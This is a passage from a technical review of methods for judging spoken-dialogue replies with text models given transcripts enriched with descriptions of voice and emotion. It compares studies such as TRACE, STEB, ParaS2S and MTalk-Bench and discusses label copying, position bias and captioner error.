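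On S2S-Arena, the rule for combining verdicts matters more than the descriptions. The plain-transcript judge with the cap (45.9%) beats TRACE with a majority vote (40.4%). Under voting, the descriptions add five to six points on both datasets, and under the cap they add about twice as much on S2S-Arena. Comparisons of a new enriched judge with an old plain one should therefore use the same rule for both.

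The researchers then removed parts of the record. Removing the emotion scores lowered TRACE's overall accuracy on S2S-Arena from 57.0% to 42.4%, below that of the plain-transcript judge, and its paralinguistics score from 48.1% to 32.8%. Removing the accent scores, the audio-quality scores or the group of pitch, loudness and rate measurements slightly raised overall accuracy. On SpeakBench, however, removing the emotion scores raised paralinguistics accuracy from 39.6% to 46.2%.

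The drop on S2S-Arena may occur because emotion2vec labels many assistant voices "neutral". If the judge treats "neutral" as a failure to respond to the user's mood, it will often answer "both bad", which is also the most common correct label. The emotion scores could then raise accuracy without helping the judge recognise a suitable voice.

Chandra and colleagues suggest letting the judge call tools to collect only the features it needs. This would keep irrelevant fields, such as accent, out of most prompts.

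### Judges that copy a supplied label

In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested how judges use TRACE-style records. They asked six models to name the emotion in each of 240 clips, in which actors speak neutral sentences with one of eight emotions. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, which received only text, and of Gemini 3 Flash.

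| Input | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and speaker details | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| The same, plus descriptions of pitch and other acoustic features | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus the classifier's emotion label | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same, but with a deliberately wrong label | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The classifier itself was right 80% of the time, so both models apparently copied its label. The acoustic descriptions barely improved on the transcript, which gave accuracy no better than guessing. When the models also received the recording, five of the six still scored 0.10 or less with the wrong label, although Gemini had scored 0.47 from the recording alone.

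This test makes copying unusually easy, because the label in the record is the answer. A judge of replies must also decide whether the emotion suits the user. But if it accepts the label just as readily, it will base that decision on any error the captioner made.

Park and colleagues also gave judges the recording along with a wrong emotion label, and varied where the label appeared in the prompt. GPT-Audio repeated the label 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the rubric, and 45% when it came after the question. Gemini followed it least often in the rubric (58%) and most often in the system instruction (85%), so no position was safe for every model. A developer should therefore test the intended judge with some deliberately wrong labels before choosing where to put the descriptions.

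Acoustic cues can be more useful than this experiment suggests. They helped in the pain study by Li and colleagues, although its task, comparing two clips of one speaker, was easier. That study gave the value of each written cue and explained what it meant, and the cues mostly worked better without the audio than with it.

### Using the verdicts as preference pairs

To train a speech model on preferences, a developer needs pairs in which one reply is marked as better. The simplest method keeps every pair for which the judge names a winner. For S2S-Arena, the paper's percentages convert to these counts:

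| | Plain-transcript judge | Audio judge | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct winner named, out of 113 pairs with a true winner | 95 (84.1%) | 98 (86.7%) | 83 (73.5%) |
| Winner named, out of 181 pairs labelled "both bad" | 133 (73.5%) | 128 (70.7%) | 88 (48.6%) |

TRACE labels about 35 more pairs correctly than the plain-transcript judge, but it picks the correct winner in 12 fewer. Its whole advantage on this dataset comes from recognising ties, which this method discards.

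TRACE would leave the developer with somewhat cleaner pairs than the plain-transcript judge. With TRACE, the developer would keep 83 correct winners and 88 winners from pairs in which neither reply was acceptable, so at most 49% of the kept pairs would be sound, compared with at most 42% for the plain-transcript judge. The true shares are lower because each judge will also have reversed some preferences or named winners between two good replies.

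Whether to prefer TRACE depends on the training method. If the model learns by imitating the winning reply, a winner with unacceptable delivery does clear harm, and TRACE selects fewer such winners. If the method needs only a ranking, the less bad of two poor replies can still provide a useful signal, so the plain-transcript judge's higher yield may matter more. But that judge's rankings can't reflect the voice, so they will mostly teach the speech model to choose better words.

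The type of error also matters. If the judge calls a tie when listeners preferred one reply, the developer loses a training example, but if it picks the wrong reply, the model learns the opposite of what listeners wanted. The 73.5% figure counts both errors the same way, so anyone using TRACE for training should measure them separately.

Saving the three labels along with the overall one would also help. To teach delivery, the developer could then keep pairs that are "both good" on content but have a winner on paralinguistics. Such pairs are scarce, since only 99 of the 497 SpeakBench pairs have any winner on paralinguistics.

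### STEB: comparing two descriptions of delivery

The judge in STEB, the speech-translation benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, has a narrower task than TRACE's. It scores how well a translated recording preserves the emotion, style and non-verbal sounds of the original. (Style here means the likely setting, such as a news broadcast or an audiobook.) It works in three steps:

1. An audio captioner writes a long description of each recording, and a separate detector marks laughs, breaths and similar sounds in the transcript.
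2. A text model shortens the description to one sentence on emotion and one on style.
3. A text judge compares the sentences for the two recordings, and the two marked transcripts, and gives each quality a score from 1 to 5.

The prompts are meant to keep the meaning of the words from influencing the result. In the second step, the model must describe the feeling in the voice, not the feeling the words suggest, and it may not substitute physical traits such as speed. For emotion, the judge receives the original transcript only as optional context. It must first name the emotion in each description, then compare category, intensity and attitude. It may not reward a match just because the topic implies the same emotion.

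The table shows how closely different judges' scores matched listeners', as Spearman correlations. The last column gives the correlation between listeners.

| Quality | Text judge, short descriptions | Text judge, full captions | Audio judge | Human-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.515 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.584 |
| Style | 0.427 | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.514 |
| Non-verbal sounds | 0.518 | 0.193 | −0.009 | 0.789 |

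The judge with full captions used the same kind of prompt and rubric, so the instruction to ignore meaning can't explain the difference between the two text judges. The shorter descriptions seem to have helped because they gave the judge less to sort through.

The text judge is furthest behind listeners on non-verbal sounds. Listeners agree on these relatively easily, but the judge depends on a detector that may miss a quiet sigh. On emotion, its scores differed from the human average by 0.73 points, compared with 0.59 between listeners, so its ranking is closer to human level than its individual scores are. The recovered share cannot be calculated because the study has no plain-transcript judge.

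Comparing two captions can fail when the captioner tends to describe different voices the same way. If it describes most voices as calm, it may label both a warm original and a flat translation "calm", and the judge will give a high score even though the translation lost the original's warmth.

Judging an assistant's reply this way would require a target description, because the reply has no original recording to match. A developer could have a language model write the target from the user's words and a description of their voice. For the anxious user, the target might be "calm and reassuring", which B's delivery would match and A's would not. The judge would then compare two short descriptions, much as in STEB, and leave the quality of the advice to a separate content verdict. A wrong description of the user's voice could still produce a wrong target.

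### Repeating the judgment and swapping the order

A language model can give different scores when it reads the same prompt twice, so STEB's judge scores each item three times. The aggregation rule depends on how far apart the scores are:

| Scores | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | Keep the agreed score | 4 |
| 4, 4, 1 | Drop a score that is two or more points from the other two | 4 |
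| 4, 4, 3 | Average all three | 3.67 |
| 2, 3, 5 | Take the median | 3 |

All three runs use the same descriptions, so repetition can reduce random variation in the judge but doesn't correct errors in the descriptions. If the captioner wrote "calm" for a flat voice, the judge reads "calm" three times. Park and colleagues found that a majority vote over five runs changed accuracy by at most 0.008 in any condition, so it didn't stop their judges from copying wrong labels.

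Pairwise judges also need a test for position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because it comes first or second. TRACE's prompt includes instructions to avoid this bias and to ignore length, but a judge may not follow them. Huo and colleagues note that *AudioJudge* had already documented both position and length bias in audio models.

Park and colleagues measured position bias by presenting each pair in both orders. The lock rate is the share of pairs for which the judge chooses the same position both times, and therefore a different clip:

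lock rate = P(position chosen in order AB = position chosen in order BA)

Qwen3-Omni-Thinking had a lock rate of 100% when the researchers joined the two clips into one recording. Its accuracy was 50%, because the better clip was in its favoured position half the time. Gemini 3 Flash's lock rate was 5% when choosing between clean and noisy clips, but 42% when choosing the more natural of two voices. Position bias may therefore be worst for the subtle differences in delivery that enrichment is meant to capture.

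These figures come from audio judges, but the same check works for a text judge. The developer runs each pair in both orders and accepts a winner only if the same reply wins twice. With TRACE, the check should cover each of the three labels before the program combines them, because a reversed content label can decide the overall verdict. Running both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge, and it doesn't show that the accepted verdicts are right, since a judge that picked winners at random would choose the same reply twice for half of the pairs.

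## Measuring how much of listeners' judgement the descriptions recover

A fair test varies only the transcript. The developer gives a text judge several versions of each transcript from one set of spoken exchanges, keeps the rubric the same, and compares the verdicts on each version with those of people who heard the recordings.

### The test and what each difference isolates

1. Several people listen to each exchange and judge the replies independently.
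2. The text judge reads plain transcripts of the same exchanges.
3. It reads them again with the captioner's tags.
4. It reads them a third time with true labels in place of the tags.
5. An audio judge receives the recordings.

In an invented example, the text judge agrees with a listener on 50% of pairs with plain transcripts, 58% with captioner tags and 64% with true labels. The audio judge agrees with a listener on 55%, and two listeners agree with each other on 80%.

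| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner tags − plain transcript | 8 points | What the working pipeline gains |
| True labels − plain transcript | 14 points | What the same format could gain without captioner errors |
| True labels − captioner tags | 6 points | Captioner loss |
| Human-human − true labels | 16 points | Format loss and judge loss together |
| Captioner tags − audio judge | 3 points | Whether describing the recording works better than supplying it |

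The recovered share is 27% with the captioner and 47% with true labels. In this example, even a perfect captioner would leave more than half of the gap unrecovered, so the developer should look at the format and the judge before trying to get a better captioner.

The comparison with the audio judge is the least controlled, because the text and audio judges are usually different models. Using one model that accepts both text and audio for both judges removes that difference.

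True labels are easy to get for the user's speech, because the actor or synthesiser was given an instruction such as "anxious". A speech model's reply has no such instruction, and even when a developer synthesises the reply in a requested style, the voice may not deliver it, so people have to listen and write the label. It also helps to test the judge with tags on the user's speech alone, on the reply alone and on both. Otherwise, a gain that comes entirely from knowing the user is anxious could be mistaken for evidence that tagging the reply's voice helps.

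Human-human agreement compares one listener with another, so the judge should also be compared with one listener at a time and the results averaged. Comparing only the judge with the majority vote, which is steadier than a single listener, would make its agreement look too high next to the human figure.

### Why the words have to be identical

A better speech model often produces both better words and a better voice. If replies differ in both, a judge can use the words alone to predict which voice listeners prefer, which makes it seem better at judging delivery than it is.

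To isolate the effect of delivery, the developer records the same reply in several ways. Reply B to the user with the interview ("That's short notice. What worries you most about it?") could sound calm in one recording and flat and hurried in another. Both recordings have the same plain transcript, so a judge that picks the calm version must have used the description.

The same method works for the user's speech. Miller and colleagues synthesised 189 sentences in two emotions each and wrote a suitable reply for each emotion. A judge that reads only the words and answers consistently gives the same answer for both versions, so its score on plain transcripts is known in advance to be exactly 50%.

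On these items, eleven audio judges scored between 47% and 65% when they received one recording at a time. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 91% when it received both recordings and had to match them to the two replies. A test should therefore present items as the judge will receive them in use, normally one exchange at a time. In longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user became frustrated, no judge exceeded 54.5% with one recording, which is only about a tenth of the way from guessing to the 88–92% that five people scored.

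Identical scripts don't guarantee identical transcripts. A recogniser may drop a word from a hurried recording, and the plain-transcript judge will then mark the reply down without any information about its pace. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) has a correction for this problem in a test of whether voice assistants change their decisions when the user's voice calls for it. Each spoken item has a text twin, in which the same assistant reads the exact script. A second system, which transcribes the speech and passes only the words to a language model, goes through the same items:

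effect of hearing = (audio − twin) for the assistant − (audio − twin) for the words-only system

If the assistant does 12 points better with audio than with the script and the words-only system does 2 points better, hearing accounts for 10 points. An assistant passes if this effect is above zero after a correction for testing many systems. For a text judge, the developer can take the enriched judge's change in score between the calm and hurried recordings and subtract the plain-transcript judge's change.

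Real replies rarely come in identical words. *WavAlign* (2026) partly works around this by having raters score the wording from the transcript alone and the delivery from the audio alone. The researchers also sampled eight replies to each prompt from the same speech model, so a judge couldn't do well just by recognising the better model. But raters scoring delivery still hear the words, and an appealing answer may make the voice seem warmer.

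The items must also leave room for the descriptions to improve the judges' scores. When Park and colleagues asked six judges which of four languages a clip was in, five scored at least 0.96 from the transcript and speaker details. Even accurate acoustic descriptions could hardly raise those scores.

### The ParaS2S comparison

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of descriptions. They sampled 200 prompts in each of four categories, in which the right reply depends on the user's emotion, sarcasm, age or gender. They paired each prompt with several replies of two kinds.

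For the first kind, a language model that knew the user's true state wrote a suitable reply, and four synthesisers (YourTTS, CosyVoice, Sesame and gpt-4o-mini-tts) each read it aloud. The researchers also had gpt-4o-mini-tts read deliberately poor replies, with tone-deaf words or an unsuitable style. The second kind came directly from three speech models: GPT-4o voice mode, Qwen2.5 Omni and GLM-4-Voice.

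Three experts scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the user's words and voice. The final score was the majority vote, and the researchers discarded replies on which all three disagreed. The text judge was GPT-4.1, which in every setup also read transcripts of both the user and the reply. The audio judge was gpt-audio. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and the experts'.

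| Information about the user | Description of the reply's delivery | Age | Gender | Emotion | Sarcasm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording (audio judge) | Recording | 0.682 | 0.637 | 0.612 | 0.541 | 0.618 |
| True labels | None | 0.851 | 0.705 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| True labels | Tone description | 0.862 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| True labels | Emotion label | 0.821 | 0.668 | 0.712 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
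| True labels | Both | 0.835 | 0.662 | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Captioner labels | Tone description | 0.821 | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.723 |

The best text judge leads the audio judge by 0.158, and 0.139 of that lead remains when the text judge gets no description of the reply's delivery. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from being given the user's state. The 0.139 also includes any effect of using two different models, one judging from text and the other from audio. But the last row supports the same reading. When guesses from captioners with PolyTone training replaced the true labels and the judge stayed the same, performance fell by 0.053 on average and by 0.076 on both emotion and sarcasm.

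That loss is nearly three times the 0.019 gained by describing the reply's tone. A developer with a similar mix of replies should first improve the captioner for the user's speech.

The tone description also has uneven effects, raising the correlation by 0.048 on sarcasm, 0.018 on emotion and 0.011 on age, but lowering it slightly on gender. Sarcasm may benefit most because answering a mock compliment in an apologetic voice is very different from answering it in a delighted one. The correlations have no confidence intervals, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

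An emotion label for the reply lowered the correlation in every category. The tone description is useful, but adding it to the emotion label recovered only part of the loss.

The captioner-label row gives the fairest comparison with the audio judge, since neither judge had true labels. The text judge still led by 0.105, but both judges are 2025 models, and audio models have improved since.

The researchers report no results for plain transcripts alone, so the total gain from enrichment is unknown. It is probably substantial, because plain text can hide whether a compliment is sarcastic, and so whether thanks or an apology is the better reply. The researchers also don't report agreement between human listeners, so both the baseline and the upper limit needed to measure how much of listeners' judgement the descriptions recover are missing.

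### Why the reply's tone added so little

The 0.019 doesn't measure how much delivery matters to listeners, because most of the variation in the experts' scores came from other sources. Their average score was 1.27 for the deliberately poor replies, about 2.8 for the speech models, and between 3.97 and 4.47 for the four synthesisers reading suitable words. Differences among those four voices account for only about 2% of the variance between the eight systems' average scores, so a description of the voice can't add much to the correlation.

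The scoring guide has a similar effect. A reply whose words respond well to the user's state can get 4 points even if the tone adds nothing, so tone often decides only the last point. Both the experts and the judge used this guide.

The four synthesisers provide a better test of delivery because they all spoke the same words. On average, the judge ranked them in the same order as the experts did, but the differences between its scores were much smaller. The table gives the gap in average score between gpt-4o-mini-tts, the experts' favourite, and YourTTS, which they rated lowest.

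| Category | Experts | Text judge with tone description |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Emotion | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Sarcasm | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The average difference the judge found was a little under two-fifths of the one the experts heard. This figure compares averages rather than individual verdicts, so it isn't a recovered share, but it is better evidence of whether the description conveys the voice. Sound quality may explain part of the gap. YourTTS dates from 2022, and the experts may have marked down a voice for sounding artificial when the captioner described it only as calm or flat.

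Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt, across only the four voices, would be more informative. This would hold the words constant and prevent the deliberately poor replies from raising the result.

### Where the judge scores too high or too low

Yang and colleagues also compared average scores, which can show whether a judge is too generous. The next table shows their results averaged over the three speech models. The judge read true labels and a tone description. The last column comes from a separate study in which ten people who had not seen the scoring guide rated the same models on 30 prompts per category.

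| Category | Text judge | Experts | Outside listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.73 | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| Emotion | 3.63 | 2.54 | 3.77 |
| Gender | 2.95 | 3.57 | 3.42 |
| Sarcasm | 2.82 | 2.47 | 3.00 |
| Average | 3.03 | 2.80 | 3.36 |

On emotion items, the judge scored the speech models' replies about 1.1 points higher than the experts did, but the four synthesisers' replies only about 0.3 points higher. The speech models therefore trailed the synthesisers by about half as much in the judge's scores as in the experts'.

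The scoring guide may be partly responsible, because it gives 4 points to a reply with fitting words and a tone that adds nothing, but 2 points to a flat response to a sad user. If the captioner writes "calm, neutral", the judge can justify either score. The experts heard the voice, so they could tell whether it was plain or noticeably cold.

The outside listeners' average score for emotion was slightly above the judge's, so by their standard the judge wasn't too generous. The comparison is rough, because they rated fewer prompts and the researchers averaged their scores instead of taking a majority vote. Still, a one-point error against three trained experts may not be an error against ordinary users. A developer has to decide which group the judge should match before correcting its scores.

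The gender result is easier to interpret. Both groups of people scored the speech models higher than the judge did, by about 0.6 and 0.5 points. The judge may have applied the guide's rules about gender-specific advice more strictly than the people did, including the experts whose group wrote the rules. This is another reason to doubt those rules.

The judge's overall error against the experts is only 0.23 points because its high emotion scores and low gender scores partly cancel out when averaged across categories.

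### What the MTalk-Bench correlations measure

MTalk-Bench, by Du and colleagues, contains 270 short conversations, divided equally among content, paralinguistics and background sound. Judges either vote between two replies or score one reply against a checklist. The two models in the table judged replies both from raw audio and from tagged transcripts. The figures are Spearman correlations between each judge's ranking of the speech models and the human ranking.

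| Judge and input | Votes: content | Votes: paralinguistics | Votes: background | Checklist: content | Checklist: paralinguistics | Checklist: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | 0.507 | 0.564 | 0.037 | 0.837 | 0.442 | 0.736 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text with tags | 0.792 | 0.592 | 0.515 | 0.912 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4o Realtime, audio | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.099 | 0.821 | 0.429 | 0.657 |
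| GPT-4o Realtime, text with tags | 0.802 | 0.594 | 0.414 | 0.618 | 0.855 | 0.798 |

The near-zero correlations for raw audio apply only to votes about background sound, such as whether a reply took account of thunder, not tone. On paralinguistic votes, the study's three audio judges scored between 0.56 and 0.70, and its eleven text judges between 0.41 and 0.59. The correlations above 0.85 come from checklists, where text with tags does have a large advantage on paralinguistics.

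The tags on the user's speech are true labels. Two annotators added the cues to the written dialogues, a third settled disagreements, and speakers then recorded the lines using the cues as directions. The text judge received transcripts of the user and the model with "any available" tags, but Du and colleagues don't say who, if anyone, tagged the models' replies. If nobody did, the judge had the same kind of information as the ParaS2S judge that was given true user labels but no description of the reply's delivery.

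A text judge could still do well on many of the checklists. In one sample item, a user first sounds neutral and inviting, then worried about the weather. The criteria ask whether the reply acknowledges the change, avoids overly enthusiastic language and offers reassurance. With a "worried" tag on the user's turn, a judge can answer all of these from the reply's words. But 37 of the 90 paralinguistic conversations test how the model speaks, such as whether it speaks slowly and clearly. For those, the judge would need a description of how the reply sounds.

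Du and colleagues also warn that text judging "underestimates paralinguistic and ambient factors". This is compatible with the high correlations, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. People gave Qwen-Omni-Turbo 78.8 out of 100 on paralinguistics, the best result among the models they rated most. Three text judges (Doubao 1.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen3) gave it between 42 and 63, and all three placed it below VITA-Audio, which people scored at 67.5. Qwen-Omni-Turbo's voice may have been better than its transcripts suggested, but the difference may partly reflect which conversations were scored, since people assessed only about half of the conversations for each model and the text judges assessed them all.

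### Ranking systems is easier than judging replies

The MTalk-Bench correlations are not comparable with the 0.776 from ParaS2S, which measures agreement on individual replies. MTalk-Bench ranks whole systems, so errors on single replies tend to average out. When the ParaS2S judge ranked eight whole systems, it matched the experts' order except for one swap between neighbours, a rank correlation of 0.976.

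The MTalk-Bench results cover 14 systems, including recorded human replies. With so few systems, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.84. Including very weak systems also makes a high correlation easier to reach. People gave SpeechGPT 2.0-preview and Westlake-Omni about 3 out of 100 for content, so a judge can rank them near the bottom without assessing delivery.

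The human ranking from votes is also unreliable for models with few votes. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. Every model starts at 1,000 and loses about 2 points for a defeat by an equal opponent. Westlake-Omni took part in only six human votes on paralinguistics and finished at 989, about what six straight defeats would produce, yet it ranked above Moshi, which had 975 after 68 votes. A judge that correctly ranked Westlake-Omni last would have correlated less well with this ranking, so the low correlations with votes are weak evidence against either kind of judge.

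Text also improved the rankings from votes on content, where tags about delivery should hardly matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.507 to 0.792. Some of the advantage on the other two dimensions may therefore come from the judges reading instead of listening. Only a plain-transcript condition could show how much.

### Which studies can give a recovered share

| Study | Plain transcript | Captioner tags | True labels | Audio judge | Human-human agreement |
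|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Yes | Reply only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | No | User and reply | User only | Yes | No |
| Du and colleagues | No | No | User; unclear for reply | Yes | On a different measure |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | Both recordings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Miller and colleagues | 50% by design | No | User only | Yes | Listeners' accuracy |

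Chandra and colleagues' figure of 38% on S2S-Arena has a wide margin of error, but it remains the most direct estimate because only they report both ends of the scale for enriched transcripts. The figure covers only descriptions of the reply. The ParaS2S results suggest that the user's state matters more on items where the right answer depends on it.

Yang and colleagues could supply the missing figures without new recordings or ratings. They would need to run their judge once more on transcripts alone and calculate how well the three experts' original scores agreed, including on the discarded replies.

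## Tracing a wrong verdict to its source

Average scores show how much a pipeline loses, but not why the judge got a particular exchange wrong. To find the cause, a developer can correct one part of the judge's input at a time and rerun the judge after each correction.

### Checking one verdict step by step

Suppose listeners preferred reply B to the user with the interview ("That's short notice. What worries you most about it?"), but the text judge chose reply A, the cheerful offer of practice questions. The developer should first repeat the judgment a few times, because if the verdict changes from run to run, a correction may seem to work by chance. The developer should also ask a second person to listen before attempting a correction. If that person prefers A, the judge may not have made an error.

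The search then has four steps:

1. Compare the transcript with the recording. If the recogniser wrote "I have my interview tomorrow morning", the judge could not know that the date had changed. Correct the words and run the judge again.
2. Compare the tags with the recording. The listener should write down what they hear before reading the tags, since a tag such as "calm" can influence what they notice.
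3. Replace any wrong tags with true labels from the same list and run the judge again. If the verdict is now right, the captioner caused the error.
4. If the verdict is still wrong, replace the labels with a careful free-text description of the voice. If that corrects the verdict, the format could not carry the cue. If it doesn't, the judge misused adequate evidence.

In the example, a captioner limited to happy, sad, angry and neutral might write "neutral". Step 3 changes nothing because the list has no better label, so a more accurate captioner with the same four labels would not have helped. In step 4, the description "anxious, voice unsteady" leads the judge to B. The description must not say what the user needs, because "needs reassurance" would give away the answer.

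The same corrections are worth making to some verdicts that were right, because two errors can cancel out, and correcting only one then makes the verdict wrong.

When a program combines several verdicts, the developer can first find out which ones affected the result. Chandra and colleagues change one of TRACE's three labels at a time to "both good", recalculate the overall label and count how often it changes. This needs no new calls to the judge. On S2S-Arena, changing the paralinguistics label altered the overall label much more often for TRACE than for the plain-transcript and audio judges. To trace a single error, the developer can instead replace the judge's label with the human label, one dimension at a time. If the human content label alone corrects the result, the tone tags are probably not the first thing to check.

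It also helps to read the judge's written reasoning. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) examined errors that four audio models made when reasoning step by step about the content of speech. More than 85% of the errors arose in the reasoning, after the model had quoted the audio correctly, and sometimes the final answer contradicted correct reasoning. Recognising tone is harder than recognising words, so the 85% figure probably doesn't apply to judging delivery, but a reader can easily spot a verdict that contradicts the judge's reasoning.

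### How a wrong tag reaches the verdict

Let *a* be the probability that a tag is right, *b* the probability that the judge is right when the tag is right, and *c* the probability that the judge is right when the tag is wrong. Every tag is either right or wrong, so the judge's accuracy is the sum of the two cases:

accuracy = ab + (1 − a)c

With a = 0.7, b = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the share of correct verdicts is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Of every 100 verdicts, 34 are wrong, and 27 of those 34 have a wrong tag. Raising *a* to 0.8 would add 8 percentage points, while a judge that made no mistakes when the tag was right would add only 7.

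The value of *c* depends on how misleading the wrong tags are. If the captioner writes "sad" for the anxious user, reply B still looks better, so the error does no harm. If it writes "excited", the judge will probably choose A. Both mistakes lower captioner accuracy equally, so a developer should also count how many wrong tags would change which reply looks better.

The formula also shows when tags do more harm than good. If the judge's accuracy with a plain transcript is *d*, tags help only when

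a > (d − c) / (b − c)

With the same *b* and *c*, the captioner has to be right more than half the time to improve accuracy on items where the words give no clue (d = 0.5). If the words alone already give 70% accuracy, it has to be right more than 75% of the time, and the captioner in the example would lower accuracy from 70% to 66%. Tags that help on a benchmark of neutral sentences could therefore lower accuracy in ordinary conversation.

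A captioner's accuracy may also owe a lot to its habits. Chen and colleagues calculate how often a model would be right if it kept its usual mix of answers but matched them to clips at random:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion *i*, and qᵢ is the share of clips whose true label is *i*. On sarcastic clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9% against a baseline of 22.5%, while Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 36.0% against a baseline of 31.0%. The two accuracies are almost equal, but much less of Baichuan-Omni's comes from using information in the clips.

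### Why errors that follow the words do more harm

Suppose the voice fits the words in 80 of 100 exchanges and contradicts them in the other 20. One captioner infers every tag from the words alone, so it is right 80 times. Another is also right 80 times, but its errors fall at random, so it is right on 16 of the 20 contradictory exchanges. With b = 0.9 and c = 0.1, both lead to 74 correct verdicts. But on the 20 contradictory exchanges, which are the main reason for adding tags, the first captioner leads to 2 correct verdicts and the second to about 15.

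Random errors also tend to even out when a developer averages many verdicts, but errors that follow the words all favour replies that suit the words. A speech model that ignores the user's tone will therefore still score too high.

The judge can't easily catch these errors either, because a tag inferred from the words fits them. A judge that discounts tags that clash with the words can catch some random errors, but it will also discount correct tags whenever the voice clashes with the words.

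Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, synthesised 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, then asked four audio models to name the emotion from the tone alone and ignore the meaning. When a sentence stated an emotion, such as "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", the models named that emotion for 80–100% of clips. They named the emotion in the voice for only 25–29%, about what a model would score by always following the words, since the words and voice agree in a quarter of the clips.

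Over the whole test, the models' answers were associated much more strongly with the emotion in the words (0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the emotion in the voice (0.08). People recognised the intended emotion in only 39–62% of the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesiser, so some of the voices were unclear. But that can't fully explain why the models followed the words even when told to ignore them.

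An acoustic classifier's label matched the emotion in the voice in 48–53% of the clips with a stated emotion, and the emotion in the words in 27–31%. The classifier was wrong about half the time, but the words had little influence on its errors. Such a classifier may be more useful to a text judge than a captioner that scores higher on ordinary speech by relying on the words.

The effect is smaller in less artificial speech. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) measured how far words and voice differed in acted sentences, television dialogue and unscripted online videos. GPT-audio received both the recording and the transcript. Each standard deviation of mismatch multiplied its odds of naming the wrong emotion by 1.15 to 1.25. On television dialogue, where the model was wrong about 42% of the time with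 the simpler prompt, that is about three more errors per 100 clips. The effect was not statistically clear for other models on the television and online speech. For anger and sadness, mismatch sometimes went with fewer errors, perhaps because those voices are distinctive.

### What confidence scores and "unclear" labels can repair

A pipeline can replace tags that have low confidence scores with "unclear", so that the judge falls back on the words. Take the earlier example, with 70 right tags in 100 and a judge that is right half the time without a tag. Suppose the captioner marks 20 items "unclear", and 15 of those would have had wrong tags. The expected number of correct verdicts rises from 66 to 70:

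65 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.5 = 70

If the confidence scores carry no information, the 20 withheld tags include only about 6 wrong ones, and the number of correct verdicts falls to about 63. With these values, withholding a tag helps only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. The developer therefore has to calibrate the scores against labelled clips, so that tags with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. Chandra and colleagues suggest such calibration, or weighting by confidence, as a future remedy for extractor errors in TRACE.

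Withholding too many tags can also do harm, as a result on training data suggests. In *Explainable and Trustworthy Speech Emotion Recognition Using Confidence Score and Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of automatic labels for pitch, volume, speed, age and gender, then trained an emotion recogniser on the more reliable examples. Average accuracy was 66.4% with all the data, 67.4% with the most reliable 80% and 63.6% with the most reliable 60%. They note that strict filtering removes difficult examples and leaves less data. A judge isn't trained on the tags it reads, but it would also lose useful evidence if the captioner marked every subtle voice "unclear".

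Confidence scores are least likely to catch errors in which the captioner tags the emotion of the words instead of the voice, because words with a clear emotion can raise the captioner's confidence score. Disagreement between tools is a more promising warning sign. If the captioner's tag matches a text model's guess from the transcript, but an acoustic classifier gives a different emotion, the pipeline could write "unclear" or send the clip to a person.

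### An audit that tests each step separately

The counterfactual audit by Miller and colleagues changes the user's tone but not the words. It uses the three tests described earlier: naming the emotion from the recording, choosing a reply when told the emotion in writing, and choosing a reply from the recording alone.

For the single-turn items, the researchers took emotionally ambiguous remarks from an existing test of voice assistants and gave each two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies without naming the emotion. To identify the emotion, a model only had to choose between the two assigned to that remark.

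The test that gives the emotion in writing uses an enriched transcript with perfect tags, but only the user's speech is tagged because the replies are plain text. Together, the three results show what probably went wrong on each item.

| Names the emotion | Chooses correctly when told it in text | If the verdict from audio is wrong | If the verdict from audio is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both skills failed | Accidental success |
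| No | Yes | The model missed the emotion | Success without naming the emotion |
| Yes | No | The model couldn't match the emotion to a reply | Success despite failing to match them in text |
| Yes | Yes | The model had both skills but didn't combine them | Reliable success |

The 26% failure rate given earlier for Gemini 3 Pro covers only the items on which it passed both component tests, about 73% of the total. DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open model, failed on 51% of the items where it had passed both, no better than a coin toss. GPT-4o more often failed at the first step, recognising the emotion.

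The pattern of results was much the same when the researchers replaced the synthetic user speech with human recordings, so synthetic voices are unlikely to explain it.

Five people judged 50 items each. Their accuracy on single-turn items ranged from 62% to 100%, and the lowest scores came from non-native English speakers. If a developer checked a perfect judge against the weakest listener alone, the judge would seem to be wrong on 38% of the items.

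### What describing first would have scored

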